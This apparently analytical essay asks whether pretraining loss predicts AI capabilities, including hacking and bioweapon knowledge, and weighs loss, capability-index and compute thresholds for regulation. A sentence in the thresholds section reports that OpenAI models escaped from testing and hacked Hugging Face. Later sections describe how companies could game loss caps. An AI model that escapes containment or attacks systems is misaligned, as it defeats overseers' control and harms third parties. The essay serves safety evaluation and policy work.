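The most accurate method made predictions from the release date by way of PC-1, but the team used Elo ratings for its actual forecasts because nearly all leading models had one.

None of the six methods uses measured loss, but the compute figures come close to it. Developers often train a small model for longer than is efficient, to make it cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues corrected for this by converting each model's compute to the smallest amount that would reach the same loss under a standard scaling law. Their figure is therefore an estimate of pretraining loss, expressed as compute. When they predicted the scores of all the models in the test groups, the typical error was 10.2 points using this figure, compared with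 8.0 using Elo ratings and 6.8 using PC-1, both of which measure the finished model. Measured loss might narrow the gap, because the scaling law doesn't account for better data or training methods.

For agents, the team tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They used METR's results for RE-Bench, which consists of research engineering tasks and gives experts a score of 1. The "simple" forecasts assume basic tools, and the "best" ones assume the strongest public software for running the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), a summary of the study, gives these forecasts:

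| Benchmark | January 2026, simple | January 2026, best | Date of reaching 90%, or 1 on RE-Bench (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for the first two benchmarks assume the best software. With simple tools, the team did not expect a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified until January 2028.

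The software forecasts were close for the best systems but too low for models using simple software. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified using just a command line and a file editor. This was 23 points above the forecast for simple software, four months before the forecast date. In November it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, somewhat below the 87% forecast for the best systems in January. The expected 33-point gap between simple and elaborate software had mostly disappeared.

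Reinforcement learning is a likely reason for the miss. A model that has practised on thousands of programming tasks learns to find the bug, write a test and try again without separate software to direct these steps. Almost all of the team's data came from models that had improved mainly through pretraining, and the team had warned that it expected training on agentic tasks to make its forecasts too cautious. Longer reasoning probably helped as well. The miss shows that a forecast based on past models can fail when the source of improvement changes, and a forecast based on loss can fail in the same way.

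### Better base models as better students

Pachocki's best reply to this is that reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have a 0.6% chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47%. Both models would score close to zero on an ordinary test, but the second would learn far more from the same training. On this view, loss measures how much capability a company can get out of a model, and Kaplan's comparisons show only that companies hadn't yet got much out of GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

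Kaplan's own figures are consistent with this. GPT-4.5 scored below o3, but it never had o3's reasoning training. Among models without that training, those with lower loss score higher. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 have losses of about 0.91, 0.904 and 0.876, and public scores of 126.2, 128.8 and 137.6. GPT-4.5 has the highest score in Epoch AI's series of record-setting non-reasoning models. The fair comparison would be between o3 and a version of GPT-4.5 given the same reinforcement learning. GPT-5.5, with about the same loss as GPT-4.5, does beat o3 by nearly 12 points, but it came out a year later and benefited from progress in post-training since then.

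Open models provide better evidence. All the models in Ivanov's experiment had received reasoning training, yet their base models' losses helped to predict their scores. Zhang and colleagues found that near-best scores after post-training rose with pretraining compute. Both results would be surprising if reinforcement learning could turn any base model into a strong agent. But newer models also did better than older ones with the same loss in Ivanov's experiment, and better than older ones of the same size in Zhang and colleagues' study. A better base model seems to help, while the improvement that developers can add to it keeps growing.

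None of this shows that reinforcement learning becomes more productive as loss falls. A model that starts 10 points higher than a weaker model and ends 10 points higher has gained no more from reinforcement learning. To test whether gains grow as loss falls, a company could take several base models with different losses, train each on the same practice tasks with the same amount of computing, and compare the gains. OpenAI and Anthropic both have the models to do this. If the gains are larger at lower loss, Pachocki is right that loss predicts more than the base model's own abilities. If they are equal, a forecaster should measure progress from reinforcement learning separately.

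The answer could also change over time. Companies began with very little reinforcement learning, so for a while they could scale it up much faster than their total computing power. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute increases it fiftyfold, but can then at most double it without buying more chips or using them more efficiently. If the gains of 2024 and 2025 came largely from this rapid scale-up, they will slow down, and differences between base models will explain more of the later progress.

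## Whether loss foretells hazardous capabilities

Nobody seems to have published a study that measures held-out loss and hazardous capability in the same models and tests how well the first predicts the second. The correlations researchers have found are with ordinary benchmarks, such as school science questions and Python exercises. OpenAI's chart lists expert-level cybersecurity among the skills that came with falling loss, but the company published that label after the skill had appeared, so the chart is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted the skill.

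Such a study would not be hard to do. Ivanov has already measured base-model losses for 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Someone could test the finished models on cybersecurity and biology, then check whether loss predicts the results better than release date does. Until someone does this, the evidence has to come from work done for other reasons.

### How an average hides a specialised skill

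Imagine a held-out set in which 0.01% of the text concerns some dangerous subject. A new model's loss on that text falls from 1.0 to 0.5. This is a big improvement, because the typical probability of the right token rises from 37% to 61%. But the overall loss falls by only:

0.0001 × (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.00005

Loss falls by that much about every three hours at the rate Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's recent models, so nobody would notice the drop on a chart. The sample of dangerous text would also be tiny. Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters were enough to rank models, but 0.01% of that is 300 characters, or about three sentences. A company's codebase may contain nothing on the subject.

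Loss can still predict a skill that the test text barely covers, as long as the skill improves with general ability. A model that becomes much better at programming probably becomes better at spotting security flaws too. The averaging problem matters most if hazardous skills can change while general ability stays the same, and there is a good experiment on this in biology.

### Removing biology from the training data

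In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all of the text. For the others, they removed documents that might teach a model about biological threats.

To build the filter, they had Llama 3.3 70B list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A looser version used a small classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the final stage, and removed only 4.96% of all documents in that stage. Both versions were broad, so much of what they removed was probably harmless biology.

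O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made a version without the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of 1,076 questions. For each question, they measured how well the model predicted each answer without showing it the others, adjusted for length, and counted the best-predicted answer as its choice.

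The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though not as far. The team found no decline on general tests, which covered common sense, reading comprehension and the 53 MMLU subjects least related to the filtered text. The effect of filtering also held up through further training on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand.

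So two models can have the same general ability and very different amounts of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues measured general ability with benchmarks, so we can only infer that held-out loss would not have shown the difference either. That inference is fairly safe if the held-out text is a company's code. Loss on a broad mixture of text might rise slightly, because the filtered models would be worse at predicting biology papers in general.

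A filtered model with a low loss would only trigger an unnecessary evaluation. But a trigger based on loss could also miss a modest model that a company or laboratory had trained heavily on virology, because the model's loss on general text would not reveal its knowledge of the subject.

The experiment is a limited guide to danger because its questions test factual knowledge, and someone who wanted to cause harm would also need practical skills. The filtered models could also use information they had never learned, answering questions about a relevant paper well when the team gave them its abstract. An agent that can search the web therefore depends less on what was in its training data and more on its general ability to understand what it finds. Loss may be a better guide to that general ability than to specialised knowledge.

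### The UK's tests of hacking ability

A general measure like held-out compression should work better for cybersecurity than for biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. Developers would also struggle to filter hacking material out of the training data without removing a lot of useful programming knowledge.

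AISI tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company with weak defences and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

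AISI built harder ranges in response. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far. This range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI included as a control, never succeeded.

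Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. We therefore can't infer from these results how often the public version would get into a real company's network. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable, provided that Sol had the same advantages. The change from no successes to 23 out of 23 is far too large to be luck.

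Other testers also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether they can carry out a whole attack. In *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives scores on two broader indexes of its own.

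| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Coding Agent Index | 65 | 67 |
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 |

The cybersecurity scores roughly doubled or better, while the general scores barely moved. Another general index might separate the two models more clearly, since each index uses a different mix of tests. On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels may not mean much for AI models. But scores rose on every cybersecurity test, and someone who watched only the Intelligence Index would have missed the change.

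### Whether the loss curve would have dated the change

Forecasters had two changes to predict. Models began to finish The Last Ones in spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released around the start of September, was the first that could take over a hardened network.

OpenAI's loss curve did not predict the first change. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.5, which came out more than a year earlier, both have a loss of about 0.876. If loss determined hacking ability, GPT-5.5 would be about as good at hacking as GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones because of what OpenAI had added after pretraining, such as reasoning and practice with tools.

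Anthropic's Mythos Preview may be a similar case. A later version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two versions share a base model, their pretraining loss is identical. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, but the Cooling Tower result is less likely to be.

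Loss was a better guide to the second change. By September it had been falling unusually fast for months, so a forecaster who trusted Pachocki's theory would have expected new capabilities of some kind, but could not have used loss to predict the date. On METR's trend line, loss falls by about 0.026 in the two months or so between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, no more than the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The actual drop could be larger, because loss falls in steps when a company finishes a new base model. Even an exact figure would not have been enough, because no earlier model had taken over Zero Energy, and research on loss thresholds for other abilities has found that a series of failures doesn't reveal the loss at which success begins.

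It is also unclear how much of the change came from pretraining. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If pretraining caused most of the change, loss was a better warning than the Intelligence Index, which showed no difference, but if reinforcement learning did, the fall in loss was partly a coincidence. OpenAI could settle this by giving the GPT-5.6 Sol base model the same later training as GPT-6 Astra and testing it on Zero Energy.

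Forecasts based on hacking ability itself were wrong too. AISI estimates the length of cybersecurity task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the new projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8-fold under the first estimate and 5.9-fold under the second. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had also expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

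AISI's forecast was still more useful than a loss curve because it predicted hacking ability directly, whereas nobody knows how to convert a fall of 0.03 in loss into hours of hacking work. When its first estimate of how fast that ability was growing proved too low, AISI could correct it within months and tell defenders how much worse the problem was.

OpenAI also relied on direct tests to judge how dangerous Astra was. Its safety framework defines a "Critical" level for cybersecurity without mentioning loss. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. Before the launch, OpenAI said that Astra's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it couldn't rule this level out.

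### Predicting which capabilities come next

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that no one on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase). The remark is a little unfair to outsiders, since OpenAI had never published the axis before. But OpenAI's own researchers had the figures for years, and no such prediction from them seems to be public.

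Pachocki expects new capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but concedes that he doesn't know which, and he treats this uncertainty as a reason to prepare early. But the right preparation depends on the hazard, which a forecast of "something new" doesn't identify. A company that expects its models to get better at hacking would strengthen its computer security, while one that expects them to get better at biology would restrict their answers about viruses.

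One possible defence is that a measure can be useful before anyone has a theory of it. Long before people could predict a metal's melting point, they could melt some tin, record the temperature with a thermometer and rely on that figure afterwards. Testers could likewise record the loss at which each dangerous ability first appeared and use the list for later models.

The loss at which a model can take over a network depends on how its developer trained it after pretraining, and developers keep getting better at this, so the value isn't fixed like the melting point of tin. A list of abilities by loss would put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 in the same place despite their different post-training. A recorded value would also apply only to one company's models and one held-out text. It might still serve as an estimate of the furthest the loss would have to fall, since later models could reach the same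 ability at a higher loss, but setting a safety standard requires knowing how much higher.

OpenAI could answer Yudkowsky now by predicting what share of the elite FrontierCyber challenges a model with a loss of 0.70 would solve, and publishing that prediction before anyone runs the test. Neither of the models that Irregular tested could solve an elite challenge, and OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2. One correct prediction wouldn't prove much, but a series of them would be the first direct evidence that loss can forecast a hazardous capability.

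### A separate test set for each hazard

If averaging hides a dangerous skill, testers could measure loss on dangerous subjects separately. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) did something similar for ordinary text, measuring how well models predicted 546 domains of English and code instead of reporting a single figure for a mixed held-out set. A government institute could do the same with confidential text on virology, toxic chemicals and computer attacks. The improvement from 1.0 to 0.5 in the earlier example would then show up as 0.5 instead of 0.00005.

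*Deep Ignorance* gives some reason to think this would work. The harder version of its biology test is close to a domain-specific loss, because it depends only on how well a model predicts the text of each answer. This test clearly separated the filtered models from the unfiltered one, while the general benchmarks did not. Ivanov's finding that losses on single datasets agree less well than losses on mixtures also fits, though some of the disagreement could be noise.

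But most of the words in a virology paper aren't about anything dangerous, so a model can reduce its loss on such papers by learning the vocabulary, the citation style and the usual order of a methods section. O'Brien and colleagues found a related problem when they trained models on filtered data and added deliberately false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable. The false documents often raised the models' test scores instead. The team suspects the models had become familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

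A better set would measure loss only on the words that express the dangerous facts, and experts would have to mark those words by hand. Even on those words, a lower loss wouldn't guarantee more correct answers, for the reasons Veličković and colleagues gave.

Testers would also need to measure more than the knowledge stored in a model, because it may have search tools. They could record its loss twice, once with no help and once with a relevant paper in the context. A model trained on filtered data might have a high loss without the paper and a low loss with it.

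A model can also have a high loss on dangerous text because its knowledge is suppressed rather than absent. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. At first the two worked about equally well. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models remained ignorant. A high loss on dangerous text is therefore reassuring only if it stays high after harmless extra training.

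For hacking, the closest equivalent to a passage of text is a reference solution, a record of how an expert took over a particular network. Testers would measure the probability that a base model gives to each of the expert's commands. Forecasts from reference solutions have worked fairly well for school mathematics, but a network usually has many ways in. The Astra models found routes into Zero Energy that AISI hadn't planned. A solution written by the network's builders might have looked quite different from what the models did, and a base model could give that solution a low probability but still be able to find another route. Several experts working independently could supply a wider range of solutions, at greater cost.

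Any collection of dangerous text and worked attacks would be a target for thieves. A leak would help attackers, and it could also put the material into training data, which would ruin the test. The safest arrangement might be for a government institute to hold the collection and run the tests itself, but it would need access to each company's base models, which are also closely guarded.

Like benchmarks, separate sets cover only the hazards that somebody thought to include. It would make sense to use loss on these sets to check for known dangers and general loss as a reason to look for unfamiliar abilities.

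For known dangers, though, testers can often measure the ability itself. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9. The main advantage of a domain-specific loss over such a test is that a company can measure it earlier, as soon as pretraining ends and before it has built an agent that can attack anything.

AISI and OpenAI could find out how much warning this would have given. Zero Energy has produced 23 successful runs, each with a sequence of commands that worked. OpenAI could measure the probability its older base models assign to those commands, leaving out the network's replies, which depend on how AISI set up the machines. If the probability rose steadily from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, testers could have seen progress in models that never took over the network. If it stayed flat until GPT-6 Astra, reference solutions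 would have given no warning either. The comparison would somewhat overstate how much warning the method gives, because OpenAI's models may predict one another's commands unusually well. It would be worth repeating with solutions written by human experts.

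## Setting and keeping a threshold based on loss

A loss figure protects people only if someone has to act on it. To make it a rule, companies or legislators would have to choose a number, attach a duty to it and decide who checks. The number has to leave enough time to act and pick out the models that matter, even once companies care where it falls. Thresholds already in use have trouble with all of this, and one of them was close to being a loss threshold.

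### Compute thresholds in current law

Legislators have so far based thresholds on the number of operations, or individual calculations, used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

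California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who releases a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report about it, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws too, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A company may exceed any of these compute thresholds, but it takes on duties when it does.

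Operations are convenient to count because a company can estimate the total before training starts, but the total is a poor guide to ability. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and guesses that the large Mythos and Fable models exceeded 10²⁶. California's threshold may therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models.

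There were earlier signs of the problem. In March 2025 Willison (2025) carried a statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking legislators since June 2026 to lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵. That would cover more models, but as training methods improved, models below the new threshold would become more capable. Nesov guesses that the methods Anthropic gained in 2026 are equivalent to about three times as much compute. If methods improved that much every year, they would offset a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about two years.

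A law can also fail for reasons unrelated to its threshold. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A law with a threshold based on loss would need duties that fit the danger, just as a law with one based on compute does.

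Developers' safety frameworks mostly define thresholds by what a model can do. One example from the Frontier Model Forum is the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. Testers might have novices act out the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often they succeed. This comes much closer to measuring the danger than any count of operations, but it is slow and expensive, so developers still need a less expensive measure to decide when to run such tests.

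### Effective compute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, used to call for tests of dangerous capabilities whenever "effective compute" rose fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing that older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a new method made training four times as efficient, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵, and the company would have had to test it even if it had bought no extra chips.

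The adjustment also removes a distortion in the raw count of operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10²² operations. A company might prefer a model a third of that size, because it is cheaper to run, and train it on nine times as much text to compensate. The two models would perform about equally well, but the smaller one would take three times as many operations to train. Both have the same effective compute, provided someone can establish that they are equally good.

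Effective compute is usually compared between models by comparing their losses. It was therefore largely a loss trigger expressed in units of computing, and it shared the weakness that Kaplan now sees in loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the fourfold threshold, but Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it solved 64% of the problems in an internal test of agentic coding, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

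机器之心 gives Anthropic's loss as 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the next two Sonnets. Capability scores rose by ten points over those two later models, but a trigger based on loss alone would not have flagged either. Anthropic's policy partly addressed this problem by calling for the tests to be repeated at regular intervals, in case fine-tuning or better tools had made a model more dangerous. A company could go further by predicting each model's score on one dangerous-capability test and tightening the trigger whenever a model did much better than predicted.

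According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic now tracks general capability with its own version of the index, which it introduced in its safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to start testing, whereas the index summarizes tests it has already run.

### How much warning a threshold gives

The warning time is the distance to a threshold divided by the speed of approach:

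years of warning = (current loss − threshold) ÷ fall in loss per year

Pachocki expects new capabilities once loss falls to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and the internal model OpenAI had in November has a loss of 0.732. The table uses the two rates that Cotra and Denain fitted, plus the low and high ends of METR's range for the recent rate.

| Fall in loss per year | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.732 to 0.70 |
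|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (old rate) | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 0.088 (low estimate of the recent rate) | 8 months | 4.4 months |
| 0.156 (fitted recent rate) | 4.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 0.22 (high estimate of the recent rate) | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |

At the fitted rate, the internal model's successors would reach a loss of 0.70 in early February 2027. The real date could be quite different because loss falls in steps. The step from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model was 0.029, and the internal model is only 0.032 above 0.70, so one more step of the same size would nearly reach it. OpenAI might have no model to learn from between the internal model and one at 0.70.

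Companies could allow for this by acting at a higher loss. To have six months of warning before loss reaches 0.70, a company would need to act at 0.711 at the old rate and 0.778 at the new one. A company that chose 0.711 in 2025, when the slow trend looked dependable, would have had less than four weeks of warning at the 2026 rate. Choosing 0.778 today would be too late, because GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is already below that.

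If gw is right that the steep fall came from a one-off backlog, these warning times are underestimates, which is the safer error. But fixing the loss value and letting the warning time vary seems backwards. It would be better to fix the warning time and recalculate the loss value whenever the trend changes.

### What mistakes cost

How much error a threshold can tolerate depends on what people have to do when a model crosses it. It makes sense to act if:

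probability of danger × cost of missing it > cost of acting

Suppose that missing a dangerous model would cost $2 billion on average. A round of safety tests that costs $2 million is then worth running whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%, while a halt in development that costs $500 million is worthwhile only above 25%. An evaluation trigger therefore has to separate models that are almost certainly harmless from the rest. A development cap has to distinguish a 20% risk from a 30% risk, and nobody knows how to do that from a loss curve.

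These costs are invented, and people disagree about what they should be. Someone who thinks a missed danger could kill everyone would set its cost high enough to make even a crude cap look worthwhile.

Allowing for uncertainty is also less disruptive with a trigger than with a cap. Suppose the best guess for the loss at which some hazard appears is 0.70, with a standard error of 0.03. To have a 95% chance of acting before the hazard appears, a company must act at about 0.75. At OpenAI's recent pace, that is nearly four months before the loss reaches 0.70. A trigger would require a few extra rounds of testing, whereas a cap would require the company to halt those four months early.

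The same loss threshold can be a tolerable trigger but a bad cap, as OpenAI's older models show. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, so any threshold that o1 reaches is also reached by GPT-4o, a much weaker model. As a trigger, the threshold would have led OpenAI to run one unnecessary round of tests, but as a cap it would have stopped the company at GPT-4o in May 2024, long before any model could take over a simulated company network.

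People who design compute caps make the same choice between errors. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would be the most robust definition, but they propose a narrower one so that companies can spend the rest of their compute on safety and on giving outsiders access to models.

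### How loss could stop tracking ability

Kaplan expects companies under a cap to let their models' loss look worse. They could do so without losing much useful skill, because most uses of a model don't depend on the exact probabilities that determine its loss.

Suppose a company mixes 5% noise into its model's predictions, spread evenly over all possible tokens. Each correct token keeps about 95% of its probability, which adds about 0.051 (−ln 0.95) to the loss. This sets the company's apparent progress back four months. But the ranking of the tokens hasn't changed, so a model that always writes its most likely token would produce the same text. This is a version of Veličković and colleagues' result that perplexity depends on well-judged confidence as well as accuracy.

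An auditor with access to the model would catch a trick that simple, but choices with an innocent explanation are harder to police. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include how a company runs the last part of pretraining, whether it trains for anything besides next-token prediction, and whether the test text has a format that the model rarely saw. An honest company might make such a choice for ordinary engineering reasons, and a company near a limit would be more easily persuaded by those reasons.

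David Manheim thinks that most other plausible measures are easier to game than loss. His view has some merit. A company can lower a benchmark score by training a model to fail certain questions, or raise it by training on similar ones. Loss on a broad body of text is harder to shift by accident because it is what pretraining improves. But a company could easily sabotage its model's loss on a known dataset, so his argument is strongest when the company neither knows the dataset nor does the measuring.

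#### Secret tests and outside measurement

If an outside body keeps the test text secret, a company can't prepare its model to do badly on that text alone. It would have to make the model worse at predicting text in general, which is more likely to harm the product. For the same reason, the text should cover many subjects.

The outside body should run the test itself, on the base model that the company trains further. Otherwise the company could submit one model and build its product from another. Recording a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters when pretraining ends would make a swap easier to detect.

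Evaluators could also read the training logs, since a company that uses loss to plan its research needs accurate figures. If the reported loss is much worse than the figures its researchers were using, the company would need to explain the difference. Evaluators could then compare the finished model's capability with what its loss would suggest. If the model does surprisingly well, the company may have reported an inflated loss, or the model may just have had a lot of reinforcement learning. Evaluators would want to know about either.

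According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the independent evaluators that the company plans to host would verify safety practices, report incidents, and monitor measurements such as how it divides up its computing.

Even when evaluators have access to confidential evidence, the public may be unable to check their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential material but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

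Loss has an advantage here because an evaluator could certify a single loss figure much more easily than a judgement about how fast research is going. Both companies have now published their losses, which suggests that they can disclose the number without revealing how they achieved it.

### What a cap leaves free

Even a perfectly honest measurement would leave a company several ways to make its products more capable under a cap on loss.

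Reinforcement learning is the most familiar. A count of operations like SB 53's would at least register the extra training, while pretraining loss can't.

A company can also let a finished model use more compute for each task. In many tests of reasoning models, accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% when the model uses 100 times as much compute to answer, though some tests level off sooner. An attempt that normally costs ten cents would then cost $10, which is too much for casual chat but very little for a successful cyberattack. The model's parameters haven't changed, so its loss and training compute stay the same.

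Better training methods make these two routes easier. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data and recipes together cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. If the same pace held at the frontier through a two-year cap, a company could build an equally good base model with less than a third of the original computing. It could use the computing it saved for reinforcement learning straight away. If the better methods produced a smaller model, it could also run more copies.

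Lorica would therefore pay at least as much attention to two things that a cap on loss doesn't restrict: the share of model-building work that AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

### Loss, a capability index and a compute cap compared

A capability index can trigger safety tests in the same way as loss, whenever a model's score passes a set value. The compute cap that Stein-Perlman favours applies to a company's research as a whole, not to any one model.

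| | Loss trigger | Capability-index trigger | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the number is available | When pretraining ends, or during it | After post-training | Continuously, from computer logs |
| Counts reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counts computing at run time | No | Yes, up to the limit set for the tests | Only when the work counts as capabilities research |
| What companies must agree on | Test text, context length and units | Tests, tools and settings | What counts as capabilities work |
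| Likely way to cheat | Report a worse loss | Submit a weaker version for testing | Relabel research or use undeclared computers |
| Slows research into better methods | No | No | Yes |

The compute cap is the only one of the three that directly slows research. It also needs the most intrusive monitoring, and it doesn't indicate when a particular model has become dangerous. A company could comply with the cap for a year and still train a model that needs urgent testing, so the cap would not remove the need for a trigger.

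The index measures something closer to what people worry about than the other trigger does, but it depends more on how testers set it up. For example, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available one, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Because the index works with any subset of its benchmarks, a company could also choose which results to submit.

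The two triggers would have behaved rather similarly at Anthropic in 2026. These are the company's own figures for seven models, from 机器之心:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model (August) | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
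| Fable 5.2 (strongest released model) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation is −0.95, and only one pair of models is in the wrong order, the August internal model and Opus 5.5. Loss did much better here than with OpenAI's models of 2024 and early 2025. However, the sample is only seven models from one company, and both measures improved steadily over these six months, which is almost enough to produce a high correlation by itself. Still, loss seems to work well as a trigger while a company's post-training changes gradually, and badly when post-training advances suddenly, as it did with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

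Suppose Anthropic had tested Fable 5 and then repeated the tests after every further fall of 0.01 in loss. It would have tested the August and November internal models. If it had instead repeated the tests after every further rise of five points on the index, it would have tested the August and September ones. September's model missed the loss threshold by 0.003, and November's missed the index threshold by half a point. With margins that small, it would be sensible to test when either measure reaches its threshold.
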